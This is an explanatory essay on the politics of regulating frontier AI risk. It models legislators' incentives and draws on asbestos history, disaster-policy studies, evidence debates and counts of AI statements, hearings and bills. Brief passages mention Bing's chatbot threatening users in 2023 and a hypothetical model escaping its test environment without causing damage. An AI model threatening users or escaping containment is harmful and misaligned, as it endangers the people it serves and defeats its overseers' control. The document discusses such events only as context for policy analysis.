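The chance p covers only the time before a legislator's next election, so it shrinks as that election approaches. Suppose a visible disaster has a 10% chance of happening in any year. A US senator then faces a 34% chance of one before her next election if she has four years left in her term, and 27% if she has three. If somebody has warned her, she backs the law with four years left but not with three. A House member, who serves two years, never faces more than 19% and so never backs it. Voters may also forget an unpopular vote over several years, which makes c lower early in a term. Both effects should make laws cluster after elections.

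Laws should also cluster after disasters. A disaster in another country can raise a legislator's estimate of p, increase the credit voters give for acting, and make it harder for opponents to object. If b rises by one point and c falls by one, the threshold is again 6.25%. Climate policy gives reason not to rely on this effect. *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change* (Grossmann, 2023) reports that the political scientist Sam Rowan found no sign that extreme temperatures or natural disasters had led local or national governments to reform their climate policies. *Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) calls the problem an "attention–policy translation failure". In the model, this happens if a disaster raises attention but leaves c unchanged.

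*Dynamic Policy Development and Implementation* (Gibbs and Shaver 2026) models how a politician's competence affects when she acts. An able politician sometimes develops a well-designed policy and an inept one never does, but voters cannot see a policy's quality unless it visibly succeeds before the election. The able politician acts as soon as she has a good design. The inept one sometimes enacts a bad policy to look like an able one whose good policy has not yet succeeded. She does this more often late in the term, when a good policy would have less time to show results. Policies enacted early are therefore better on average. The gap is smaller where results take long to appear, which probably includes frontier AI, so voters could learn little from the date of an AI law.

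A legislator also has options between a law and silence. Suppose she can call for a study that offends nobody and halves her share of the blame, from 0.5 to 0.25. Her expected loss is then 5p, compared with 10p for doing nothing and 2.5 + 2p for backing the law. Her expected loss is lower with the study than with the law until p reaches about 83%, so a legislator who would have backed a law at 40% now calls for the study instead. A voluntary code signed by the developers is attractive for the same reason. The more blame such substitutes deflect, the fewer laws a given level of fear produces.

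A late start date lowers c, because companies may fight a law less hard if its costs begin only after the election. In Weaver's account, automatic pension cuts have a similar appeal for politicians, who can keep "clean hands" if the cuts come too late for voters to punish them. He also notes that delay can have nothing to do with danger, since a party that expects to bargain from a stronger position after the next election has little reason to concede anything before it.

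### Published models of neglected prevention

In the simple model, voters punish a warned legislator who fails to act. In Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019), by contrast, politicians know their own motives but voters do not. Fully rational voters can then be certain that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters, yet still re-elect them at very high rates, and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

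*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) places this result among explanations based on mistrust, in which voters expect governments to spend prevention money corruptly or wastefully. A voter who cannot tell a public-spirited programme from a self-serving one may treat a large budget as a bad sign. The credit b is then negative, and at −0.5 the threshold for action rises to 43.75%. For frontier AI, a similar voter might suspect that the biggest developers had written a licensing scheme to keep out rivals. Telling this voter more about the danger would not help much, because she already believes in it and needs a reason to trust the remedy.

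*When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, in UConn Today, describes a small experiment that fits this account. Talbot Andrews and colleagues gave thirty students real money and made some of them leaders, who alone knew what it would cost to prevent a simulated disaster. The leaders could exaggerate the cost, and when they stood to profit from doing so, the other students trusted them less and contributed less. Andrews suggests committing funds to specific uses in advance. An AI law could similarly name the tests a regulator must run and require it to publish what it spends on them.

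Officials may get little credit for successful prevention, even from voters who trust the government, because there is little to see. *The Curse of Intangibility*, a work in progress, adds that people may be unable to tell successful prevention from luck. For example, Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025) notes that few people credit the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that reduced ozone-depleting substances, with preventing skin cancers. Fox and Van Weelden (2015), in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, study a policymaker whose actions the public cannot see and whose ability it judges by results. When a crisis is rare enough, the policymaker neglects prevention, even if the crisis could be catastrophic, and works instead on things that benefit people in ordinary times.

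Li and Zhou's *A Model of Crisis Management* (2020) shows how success can discredit a precaution. In the model, the government knows that a crisis is severe, but a citizen is unsure and judges the response by its outcome. Suppose she is 55% sure the crisis is severe, strong action averts disaster 80% of the time and weak action 30%, and strong action costs a quarter as much as the disaster. She will approve of strong action only if, after seeing the outcome, she is at least 50% sure the crisis was severe.

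If strong action works, she takes the calm as evidence that the crisis was mild. Her belief that it was severe falls to 49%, and she disapproves. If strong action fails, she becomes certain that the crisis was severe and approves. Strong action therefore wins her approval only in the 20% of cases when it fails, while weak action wins it in the 30% when the country is lucky. A government that cares only about approval chooses weak action despite what it knows. Li and Zhou mention Gerald Ford, whom critics ridiculed for his campaign against a 1976 influenza strain that proved less deadly than expected.

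A second country can ease this problem if it faces the same crisis later, sees the first country's calm and does too little, because its disaster then vindicates the first government. Legislators in California or Brussels who regulated AI early could benefit in this way from a disaster elsewhere. But frontier models cross borders easily, so a failure under lax rules might also harm people in the strict jurisdiction, and voters there might conclude that the strict rules had achieved nothing.

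*Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) finds that electoral pressure leads a government to spend too much on counterterrorism that voters can see, compared with less visible work. The equivalent for AI would be many summits and task forces but too few engineers checking the developers' security.

Legislators may also misjudge b. Gilens and colleagues report that large majorities of American adults in their surveys support more spending on disaster prevention, even at the expense of other programmes, and reward candidates for it more than for relief. They cite other research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. If a legislator believes that b is 0.5 when it is really 2.5, she waits until the chance of disaster reaches 31.25%, although acting would benefit her from 6.25%. The surveys may overstate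 how much voters reward prevention, because they asked about hypothetical candidates, and studies of real elections have found that voters reward relief but not prevention.

### When waiting is the right decision

Delay can also serve the public. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and a law costing £10 billion would remove it. Legislators can pass the law now or wait a year, learn whether the danger is real, and pass the law only if it is. If the danger is real, waiting costs £30 billion, made up of £20 billion in damage during the year and £10 billion for the law. Acting now costs £10 billion for certain, while waiting costs an average of 20% of £30 billion, or £6 billion. Waiting is better because there is an 80% chance that the law is unnecessary.

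If the damage during the year would be £60 billion, waiting costs £14 billion on average and acting now is better. The two options are equally good at £40 billion, which irreversible harm can easily exceed because the loss includes everything people would have had in later years. If criminals copy a dangerous model, nobody can retrieve the copies, whatever is discovered later. If everyone could die, the damage from one year of waiting has no obvious upper limit, so even a small probability of that outcome can justify acting now. Laws can also have effects that are hard to undo, such as driving developers abroad, though a review date reduces that risk.

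Two papers describe conditions under which delay makes sense. *If You Only Have a Hammer* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues) compares early prevention with late attempts to calm an armed conflict, and finds that the best time to intervene depends on how well policymakers can forecast. *Useless Prevention vs. Costly Remediation* (Forand 2015) considers a funder dealing with an agency that knows more about a problem and may exaggerate it. The funder can pay for prevention that may be needless, or keep budgets low until disasters show that prevention is needed. Waiting is tolerable only if the country can recover from the disasters.

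Waiting can also mislead people, because a run of good luck may cause them to underestimate a poorly understood risk and take too little care, as Benoît and Dubra (2007) argue in *The Problem of Prevention*. Several more years without an AI catastrophe would be some evidence of safety, but only weak evidence if models kept becoming more capable.

The case for waiting depends on useful information arriving in time. A legislator who is waiting for that reason should want developers to report incidents and independent experts to test models in the meantime, and she should be able to name findings that would change her mind. A legislator who is avoiding blame would rather not have those findings, or at least not in public. The two may vote the same way on an AI safety law for years, but they should vote differently on funding a testing institute.

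### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the legislator's convictions. If she values doing what she thinks is right as much as one point of vote share, her threshold falls to 18.75%. If she values it at more than 2.5 points, she backs the law even if she expects no disaster before the election. Conviction probably explains much of what members do after announcing their retirement, when b and c no longer matter to them.

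The model also assumes that she has made this calculation. One of Nathan and Hyams' interviewees compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have little time for anything but the next task. A legislator that busy may never form a view of p, in which case her silence would be due to inattention.

Party leaders can raise c by threatening her committee seat, or keep the bill off the floor, which makes her own threshold irrelevant. They can also push her to act. Bussell argues in *Shocks and Politics* (2025) that governments prepare for natural hazards when their ruling elites are motivated and the state is capable.

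Ambition makes b vary among members. The first legislator to take up frontier AI may gain press coverage, expertise and a national reputation, which could be worth more than 3 points to someone planning to run for higher office. The tenth legislator to sign the same bill gains almost none of this. The model is therefore poor at predicting who will introduce the first bill, though it is better at predicting whether enough colleagues will support it for it to pass.

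## Evidence from earlier dangers: asbestos, climate change and disasters

A legislator's choice between acting and keeping quiet depends on how much credit voters give for prevention and how much blame they assign after a disaster. Frontier AI is too new for researchers to measure either, but they have used the longer history of natural disasters and industrial hazards to study how voters, legislators and ministers behave.

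### Credit for preventing disasters

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared how American counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in each county over the three years before each election. The spending covered relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency training. They compared each county with its own record in other years and removed national swings, so that a county that always votes Republican or often floods would not distort the result.

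When disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 per resident, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the county's vote. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, not collective relief such as money for clearing debris. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, even when a president started and finished the projects within one term, so confusion over which president deserved the credit probably does not explain the result.

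Disaster preparedness was a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by about $49.4 million, or roughly $7 for each dollar spent. Savings in later years, adjusted for interest and for projects wearing out, raised the total to about $15 for each dollar. These figures are averages over projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project would probably save less. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the government spent about $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

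Gilens and colleagues dispute the inference that voters don't want prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% put prevention ahead of relief and 20% did the reverse. Respondents also rated hypothetical governors who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending or declined to. Extra spending on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much additional support as extra spending on relief. A second survey in 2023, when Covid was less prominent, again found that most people put prevention first.

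Gilens and colleagues also looked at real referendums. Voters approved 82% of the 11 state referendums between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with disaster prevention, compared with 75% of all similar referendums. If one more of the 11 had failed, the approval rate for prevention would have been slightly below 75%. Legislatures had also timed some of these votes to follow a disaster. These results show that voters will pay for prevention when asked directly, but not that they prefer it to other spending.

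Both studies can be right if voters value prevention but rarely hear about it. Survey respondents knew what each governor had done, but few voters in a real election know that their county received a flood-control grant. Project Impact, a programme of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in the late 1990s, offers some support for this. It gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats' vote share changed about 1.9 points more in their favour in those places than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra warn that other differences between the counties could explain this.

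Nicholas Short, a co-author of the surveys, says in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that officials should feel "emboldened" to invest in prevention. His advice is sound only for officials who can also get the public to notice that investment.

### Forty years of asbestos policy

Twight developed an account of how legislators shift from claiming credit to avoiding blame. She tested it against the history of American asbestos policy from the 1920s to the 1980s, using hearings, statutes and agency rules. Until the mid-1930s Congress openly helped the industry by setting tariffs of 10% to 40% on imported asbestos products. Industry advocates passed samples around the committee room for members to admire.

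By the 1930s, parts of the US government knew that asbestos was dangerous. In 1932 the Bureau of Mines told a company that asbestos dust was among the most dangerous dusts people were exposed to. The Public Health Service published reports on lung disease among asbestos workers in 1935 and 1938. In 1941 a Navy medical officer wrote that shipyards were not protecting their men as they should. About 4.5 million people worked with asbestos in American shipyards during the Second World War without any warning.

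Major regulation of asbestos did not begin until the 1970s. Between 1935 and 1963 the Bureau of Mines' yearbook listed no articles on the health hazards. The government subsidised asbestos exploration as late as 1963, although officials had acknowledged that defence needs were met. Between 1967 and 1977 Congress approved 200 contracts to sell asbestos from the national stockpile.

This looks like strategic avoidance, but the evidence is better for agencies than for elected officials. The Bureau existed to promote mining and the Navy to build ships, and neither had much reason to tell Congress about the hazard. Senators did receive a list in 1936 that named asbestosis among the diseases for which a state paid compensation, but the hearing was mainly about silicosis, which often killed workers within months. Asbestos diseases took 20 to 40 years to appear. Twight concludes that the average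 member knew little, so their silence would be inattention, but that specialists on the relevant committees had both the information and a motive to keep it quiet. She infers that motive from their actions, since she has no private letters in which a member explains it.

The change came in about 1970, when legislators could no longer control what the public knew. A scientific conference in 1964 had drawn worldwide attention to the cancers, wartime shipyard workers were falling ill, and their lawsuits attracted reporters. By 1978 half of Americans knew that asbestos was harmful. Asbestos had been killing people for decades before the change, so the timing fits the theory that politicians respond more to visible harm and potential blame than to harm itself.

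Congress then delegated the problem to agencies, whose rules often looked stricter than they were. The limit on asbestos in workplace air fell from 12 fibres per cubic centimetre in 1971 to 5 in 1972, 2 in 1976 and 0.2 in 1986. But under the 1972 limit a worker could inhale 30 to 50 million fibres in a shift, and the rule did not count fibres of 5 microns or shorter. Delegation also gave Congress somebody to blame. The Consumer Product Safety Commission learned from a report it commissioned in 1977 that some hairdryers contained asbestos, but did not pursue the matter. After a television station broadcast its own tests in 1979, members of Congress summoned the commission to a hearing and criticised it.

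Asbestos regulation may have become excessive in the late 1980s. Critics said that the 1987 regulations on asbestos in schools cost huge sums and often increased the risk, and that the 1989 ban on asbestos products cost far more per life saved than other federal safety programmes. A federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in 1991. Twight had written that the incentives in her theory encourage regulation that is "first late, then inadequate, and finally perhaps excessive". One hazard in one country cannot establish a general pattern, especially as she developed the theory alongside the case.

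### The dispute over evidence

Politicians can also postpone a decision by saying the science is unsettled. In *Why Are Policy Innovations Rare and So Often Negative?* (2014), the political scientist Michael Howlett applied blame avoidance to climate change. He argued that governments facing an uncertain problem, and remedies that might visibly fail, have reason to deny or play down the problem instead of trying something new. The argument is mainly theoretical and does not separate fear of blame from other causes of inaction. Gilens and colleagues point out that Americans can strongly oppose climate measures when the personal costs are obvious, and that climate change is among the most polarised subjects in politics. Either fact could keep a government from acting even if it did not fear blame.

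Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, extend the complaint to AI, arguing that the available evidence is biased towards showing that systems are safe. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Laboratory tests predict effects on society poorly. A dangerous system can also work well until it fails, as the space shuttle Challenger did on nine flights before it exploded in 1986.

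Casper and colleagues argue that industries have long used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The paper puts these statements beside a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047, partly on the grounds that current evidence did not support its precautions. The reader has to guess which danger each quotation is about.

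The resemblance shows that the argument is easy to misuse, but not that it is wrong about AI. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had reported that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was asking for evidence that largely existed. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI models cause catastrophes. Tobacco and fossil fuels are also cases in which the danger turned out to be real. The 1976 influenza campaign, in which the feared epidemic never came, could support the opposite lesson. A fair test would count both kinds of case, and neither side of the dispute has done this.

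Newsom took the evidence-first side when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that policy must rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to understand what risk AI adds to existing computer systems before they write new kinds of rules. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that estimates of the risk from highly advanced AI mean little because there is no past data to check them against. The late asbestos rules support this side because they suggest that alarmed legislators can impose large costs for little safety. Healy and Malhotra suggest that airline security after the 11 September 2001 attacks may be another example.

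Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors take a more moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), asking for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 had links to companies that future rules might affect, and that the article did not disclose those links. Readers should know about the links, but they don't determine whether the argument is right.

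The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems. But they say it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, such as duties to register models, document risks and report incidents, because these produce the missing evidence. Bommasani and his co-authors also favour registration and incident reporting, though they do not say what part regulators should play.

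Developers have two main objections to process rules. The first is the burden, which Casper and colleagues consider light because the largest companies have already promised to do much of the work, though smaller developers might disagree. The second is that the documents could lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers or courts. The worry is still realistic, because lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing for this reason.

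Casper and colleagues listed 15 measures that would produce evidence about AI. In February 2025 the European Union had 14 of them at least in part, and the United Kingdom had one, its AI Security Institute.

### How long laws take after a disaster

A disaster can end an argument about evidence, but the time until a law passes varies widely.

| Event | Law that followed | Time to enactment |
|---|---|---|
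| West German maker withdraws thalidomide, November 1961 | US drug amendments, October 1962 | 10 months |
| Hurricane Betsy, September 1965 | Flood Control Act, October 1965 | Under 2 months |
| Hurricane Katrina, August 2005 | Federal reform of emergency management, October 2006 | 13 months |
| Hurricane Katrina, August 2005 | California's Proposition 1E, November 2006 | 14 months |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, April 2010 | No federal statute on drilling safety | None |

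Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, because the US drug regulator had held up its approval. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and already had a bill before Congress, but it was stalled until July 1962, when newspapers reported how narrowly Americans had escaped. President Kennedy signed an amended version less than three months later. Its best-known requirement, that companies prove their drugs work, had little to do with thalidomide, whose problem was safety. This fits Kingdon's theory, since the proposal that became law existed before the disaster.

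After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans, Congress approved better defences within weeks, but the expected completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008. The work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina hit. For a danger like this, how quickly a law passes can matter less than how soon it starts to protect people.

In January 2005 Californian officials called the weak levees of the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". Voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control only after Hurricane Katrina, which the measure's supporters mentioned on the ballot. In Los Angeles County, 67% voted yes, although most of the spending would not directly help the county. Concern faded faster in New Orleans itself. In late 2006, 30% of residents named flood defences as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named them as the top concern.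 The two polls asked different questions, which probably exaggerates the fall.

Katrina was an exception. Healy and Malhotra found that, across all the counties and years they studied, relief spending rose with disaster damage but spending to prepare for future disasters did not.

The Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers and caused a spill that dominated the news for months. The House passed a bill on offshore drilling in July 2010, but its supporters were blocked in the Senate, which never voted on it. The Interior Department reorganised its drilling regulator and tightened the rules using powers it already had. In 2012 Congress passed a law that sent most of the civil penalties to the Gulf coast, but the spill led to no statute on prevention.

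These cases show that a disaster can lead to a law within weeks, within a year or not at all. They are a few famous examples, so they don't show how often each outcome happens.

### Inquiries

A government can also respond to a disaster by appointing an inquiry. In Britain the choice is largely up to ministers, because the Inquiries Act 2005 says that a minister "may" set one up where there is public concern. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2010), in *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, compared British issues that had led to an inquiry with a random sample of those that had not. Coders judged how close the blame lay to the government, counting companies and local authorities as remote. Short-term blame avoidance, media attention and the government's popularity all strongly influenced the decision to appoint an inquiry.

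Sulitzeanu-Kenan's *Scything the grass* (2007) tracked media coverage of 40 British events between 1984 and 2003, and found that attention faded no faster after the appointment of an inquiry than it did for events without one. An inquiry is therefore unlikely to make reporters lose interest, although critics often say that ministers use inquiries to sideline awkward subjects. A minister may still benefit if an inquiry lets her decline to comment until it reports, but the study did not measure this.

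Inquiries often come late. The Institute for Government's *How government inquiries succeed* (2025) notes that the inquiries into the Post Office and infected blood scandals followed several failed investigations and long campaigns by victims and their families. A catastrophe that has not happened has no victims to campaign for an inquiry, so pressure for one into frontier AI has to come from people such as scientists, company staff and backbenchers, who can speak only about what might happen.

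### Differences from frontier AI

Healy and Malhotra could estimate the value of disaster preparedness because disasters are common. In 95% of their county records, at least one event had caused $50,000 or more in damage in the three years before the election. Frontier AI has no such record. The incidents of 2026 revealed weaknesses in testing but did not cause harm on that scale, so nobody can yet calculate how much a dollar spent on AI safety saves. Legislators who want such figures before acting would have to wait for several disasters.

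Another difference is that AI changes quickly. Regulators took 15 years to lower the workplace limit on asbestos from 12 fibres to 0.2, and the mineral did not change in that time. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a rule that names a specific capability or test may be out of date before it takes effect. Casper and colleagues defend rules that apply above a set amount of computing power or cost. They admit that these are crude measures of danger, but think governments may have nothing better until they have agencies that can evaluate models well. A badly placed threshold would cause some unnecessary paperwork if it triggered a reporting duty, but could do much more harm if it triggered a ban.

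The small number of frontier developers both helps and hinders action on AI risk. Inspectors have only a few companies to watch, and one employee's warning can reach the whole world, whereas knowledge of asbestos stayed for decades within agencies that had little reason to share it. But after an accident, politicians can easily blame a few famous companies. If voters also put most of the blame on the developer, legislators have less to fear from ignoring warnings, and so less reason to act on them.

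Judging by the asbestos rules, an AI law that offers more reassurance than protection would have limits that sound strict but definitions that leave out much of the danger, as the fibre count did. A duty to report AI incidents could have the same flaw if it covered only incidents that had already caused injury, because no one would have to report a model that escaped its test environment but did no damage.

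## Counts of statements, hearings and bills on AI risk

Researchers, journalists and lawyers have counted politicians' statements about AI, the witnesses who testify about it and the bills that mention it. Most of these counts cover AI as a whole, of which catastrophic risk is a small part.

### What members of Congress have said

In January 2026 an independent researcher published a survey of public statements by every member of Congress. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's remarks on AI. Another model, GPT-4o, scored how seriously members took artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people), how worried they were about danger to humanity, and how much they stressed competition with China. Roughly 20 members took AGI seriously. The search found no substantial quotation on AI for 151 others.

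The scores depend on how a model interpreted a vague standard, and the researcher, who checked some of them by hand, called them noisy. The published list has 21 names, including seven members who worried only or mainly about losing a race to China. Representative Dan Crenshaw is on it because of a podcast he recorded in 2023.

A hearing held seven months earlier offers a rough check on the list. Transformer's June 2025 newsletter report *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes seven members of a House committee on China discussing the dangers of advanced AI. Only three of the seven are on the January list. The four who are not include Dusty Johnson of South Dakota, who said that anybody who felt no urgency was not paying attention.

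Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since, and it is probably out of date. On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Senator Mark Warner, who was not on the list, introduced a bill on testing frontier models, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

In June 2026 the Washington news site NOTUS published a database that classifies members of Congress as critical of AI, positive about it or mixed. Its reporter found enough statements and bills to classify 256 members, just under half of the total. Of those, nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. The January survey had found no party divide over AGI, but the two results are compatible. A member could count as critical in the NOTUS database for defending privacy or state regulation without mentioning catastrophe.

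The reporter emailed every member to ask whether the label was right, and the replies may be more revealing than the totals. About a dozen Democrats moved out of the critical group after their offices protested that the word was too simple, while only one Democrat objected to being called positive. Representative Dave Min of California had warned at a roundtable of "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI, according to his office's published account, but he sent NOTUS a milder statement that began with AI's exciting innovations. He seems to have wanted to avoid the political harm of appearing hostile to AI, but "critical" was a crude label, and a member with mixed views would also have objected to it.

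### Turning the January count into shares

Congress has 535 voting seats. Ignoring vacancies, the January figures divide them as follows.

| Group | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No substantial statement on AI found | 151 | 28% |
| Spoke about AI but not listed as taking AGI seriously | 363 | 68% |
| Listed, but worried only or mainly about China | 7 | 1% |
| Listed, with at least some worry about safety | 14 | 3% |

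Obstacles to passing a law cannot explain much of this, because members who want a law and cannot get one usually say so, and at most 3% had done so. Even if the search missed as many worried members as it found, the share would be only about 5%. The survey did not count arguments that the danger is small, so some of the 363 may sincerely believe that it is.

Inattention best fits the 151 members who said nothing about AI. A member who wanted to avoid talking about catastrophe could still have won easy credit by denouncing deepfakes, so complete silence on AI suggests a lack of time or interest. The 363 who talked only about other parts of AI are harder to explain. They knew that AI was a political subject, but both a busy member and an evasive one would discuss it without mentioning catastrophe.

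### Who testifies, and about what

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 5 witnesses appeared at congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Attention jumped after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and then slipped, but not to its old level. This is much as Downs would have expected, although the trigger was a popular product rather than a disaster.

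Industry's share of the witnesses rose from 13% in the 2017–18 Congress to 37% in the one that began in 2025. The government's share fell from 35% to 10%, and academics' share fell from 26% to 15%. Developers now supply much of the testimony, so they have not needed to keep Congress from discussing AI.

Stanford HAI sorts the witnesses into 12 subjects, none of which is catastrophic risk. Between 2017 and 2025, it counted 113 witnesses under general AI governance and 74 under national security. The hearing on China that alarmed Dusty Johnson would probably fall under national security, and readers could not identify it from the totals.

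Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed testimony from six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 21 witnesses and lasted about 15 hours in total. Leach classified the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages of testimony, usually about three lines long, into themes.

Leach's claim that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" may be too strong. In the paper's results, industry accounts for ten of 16 participants, or 63%, but ten of the 21 witnesses would be just under half. Some witnesses, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, count as both academic and industry.

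In Leach's reading, three ideas dominated the hearings: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead it for the sake of the country's values. Senators often repeated the claim about benefits without the witnesses' qualifications. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that current systems could not yet help cure cancer, but the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

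The idea that AI is unstoppable matters most for the agenda. Blumenthal acknowledged that experts had called for a pause in development but said he did not expect one, although he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Bachrach and Baratz would see this as a dominant belief that defeats a proposal before anyone has to vote on it. Blumenthal may also simply have been making a forecast, and so far no pause has happened.

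Leach suggests that senators took such ideas from industry, but the evidence is uneven. An executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA told the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, though Senator Cory Booker had already used the same image at the first. One person coded the hearings for ideas that served industry, and the paper does not count how often each idea came up or how often witnesses warned of catastrophe.

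Some witnesses gave such warnings. Altman told senators that his worst fear was causing significant harm to the world, so those present cannot claim they were not warned.

### Bills and laws

The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), as updated on 3 August, has four sections: civil liberties and consumer protection, restrictions on developers, employment, and directives to the government. The section on civil liberties and consumer protection lists 27 bills on subjects such as deepfakes, fraud, elections and musicians' rights, and none deals with catastrophic risk. The section on developers mixes limits on AI in sports betting with controls on chip exports and age checks for chatbots. Counting frontier safety bills therefore requires reading each entry, and the count would cover only the bills that Steptoe chose to include. The one enacted law on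 the list, the Take It Down Act, concerns intimate images published without consent.

State legislatures pass far more AI laws. Stanford HAI counted 150 state AI laws in 2025 whose text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", up from fewer than ten in 2020. Its timeline of major events in 2025 lists one state law on the safety of large models, California's SB 53. Even if two more of the 150 counted as frontier safety laws, the share would be only 2%. States had enacted more than 100 new AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026).

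A share of 2% is consistent with legislators preferring subjects on which they can claim credit, since deepfakes have victims who can stand beside a governor at a bill signing. But the harm to those victims is also a good reason to legislate. And a low share does not prove neglect, because one law binding every frontier developer could matter more than 50 laws on narrower uses.

### Parliaments and newspapers elsewhere

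In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of Britain and the United States. A deliberately broad keyword search flagged 1.06% of speeches as possibly about AI in 2023 and 1.70% in early 2026. A language model then picked out the flagged speeches that connected AI with work. Its labels matched a human coder's on 97.8% of 538 test speeches, a much stricter check than the one used for the January survey.

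Speeches about AI and work grew from 18.0% to 33.8% of the flagged speeches, so those on all other AI subjects rose only from about 0.87% to 1.13% of all speeches. That 1.13% includes speeches on deepfakes, defence and health care, as well as any on catastrophic risk that do not also discuss jobs. This last group therefore makes up at most about one speech in 90, and probably far fewer.

After allowing for ideology, country and year, Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were more likely to call AI an opportunity for workers, while opposition parties were more likely to call it a threat. Governing politicians may prefer to talk about benefits because they would be blamed for harm, but they also have growth to promote and AI strategies to defend.

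The data stop before the incidents of summer 2026. They cover only lower houses and single-chamber parliaments, so they miss House of Lords debates on superintelligence. They also leave out the European Parliament, for which there seems to be no equivalent count. Mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*. Chueri and Törnberg's search flagged about 5,800 speeches a year in fewer than half as many countries, so the two counts clearly measure different things.

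*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. It found 318 articles that mentioned AI and judged 74 to be really about it. Three readers then coded whether each article's main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk (hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence) or no risk. None of the 14 articles by politicians concerned long-term risk, compared with eight of the 31 by academics.

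The contrast is weaker than it looks. Only 11 of the 74 articles dealt with long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of those. A random sample of 14 articles would include none of the 11 about one time in ten. The results table also assigns a risk category to only 12 articles by politicians, not 14. Newspaper editors choose what to print, so the study cannot show what politicians submitted.

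After the OpenAI incident, one British politician complained to Fortune (2026) that reports of it appeared far down the news. Counting coverage before and after July 2026 could show whether that was typical.

### What silence leaves open

A member who has never heard of catastrophic risk and one who has had three briefings and decided to say nothing look the same in all of these counts. Telling them apart would require a separate record of what each member knew and when.

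Counts of public statements miss what politicians say in private, though such remarks occasionally become public. Representative Seth Magaziner told NOTUS that in 2023 Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, had described AI to him as the most important issue Congress would face. His recollection does not show whether she had catastrophe in mind. The record is clearer for British ministers. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, the current and previous governments have both acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI, so ignorance of that risk cannot explain the lack of a law.

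The closest thing to a systematic record comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes briefing British parliamentarians for the group. About 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots, and their small staffs had little time to study it. When asked, one in three publicly backed a statement that mentions the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation.

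This is good evidence of inattention, because many had been quiet for lack of information and a third spoke up soon after getting it. It is less clear why the other two-thirds did not sign. They may have feared the consequences, doubted the danger or disliked putting their names to a campaign's wording.

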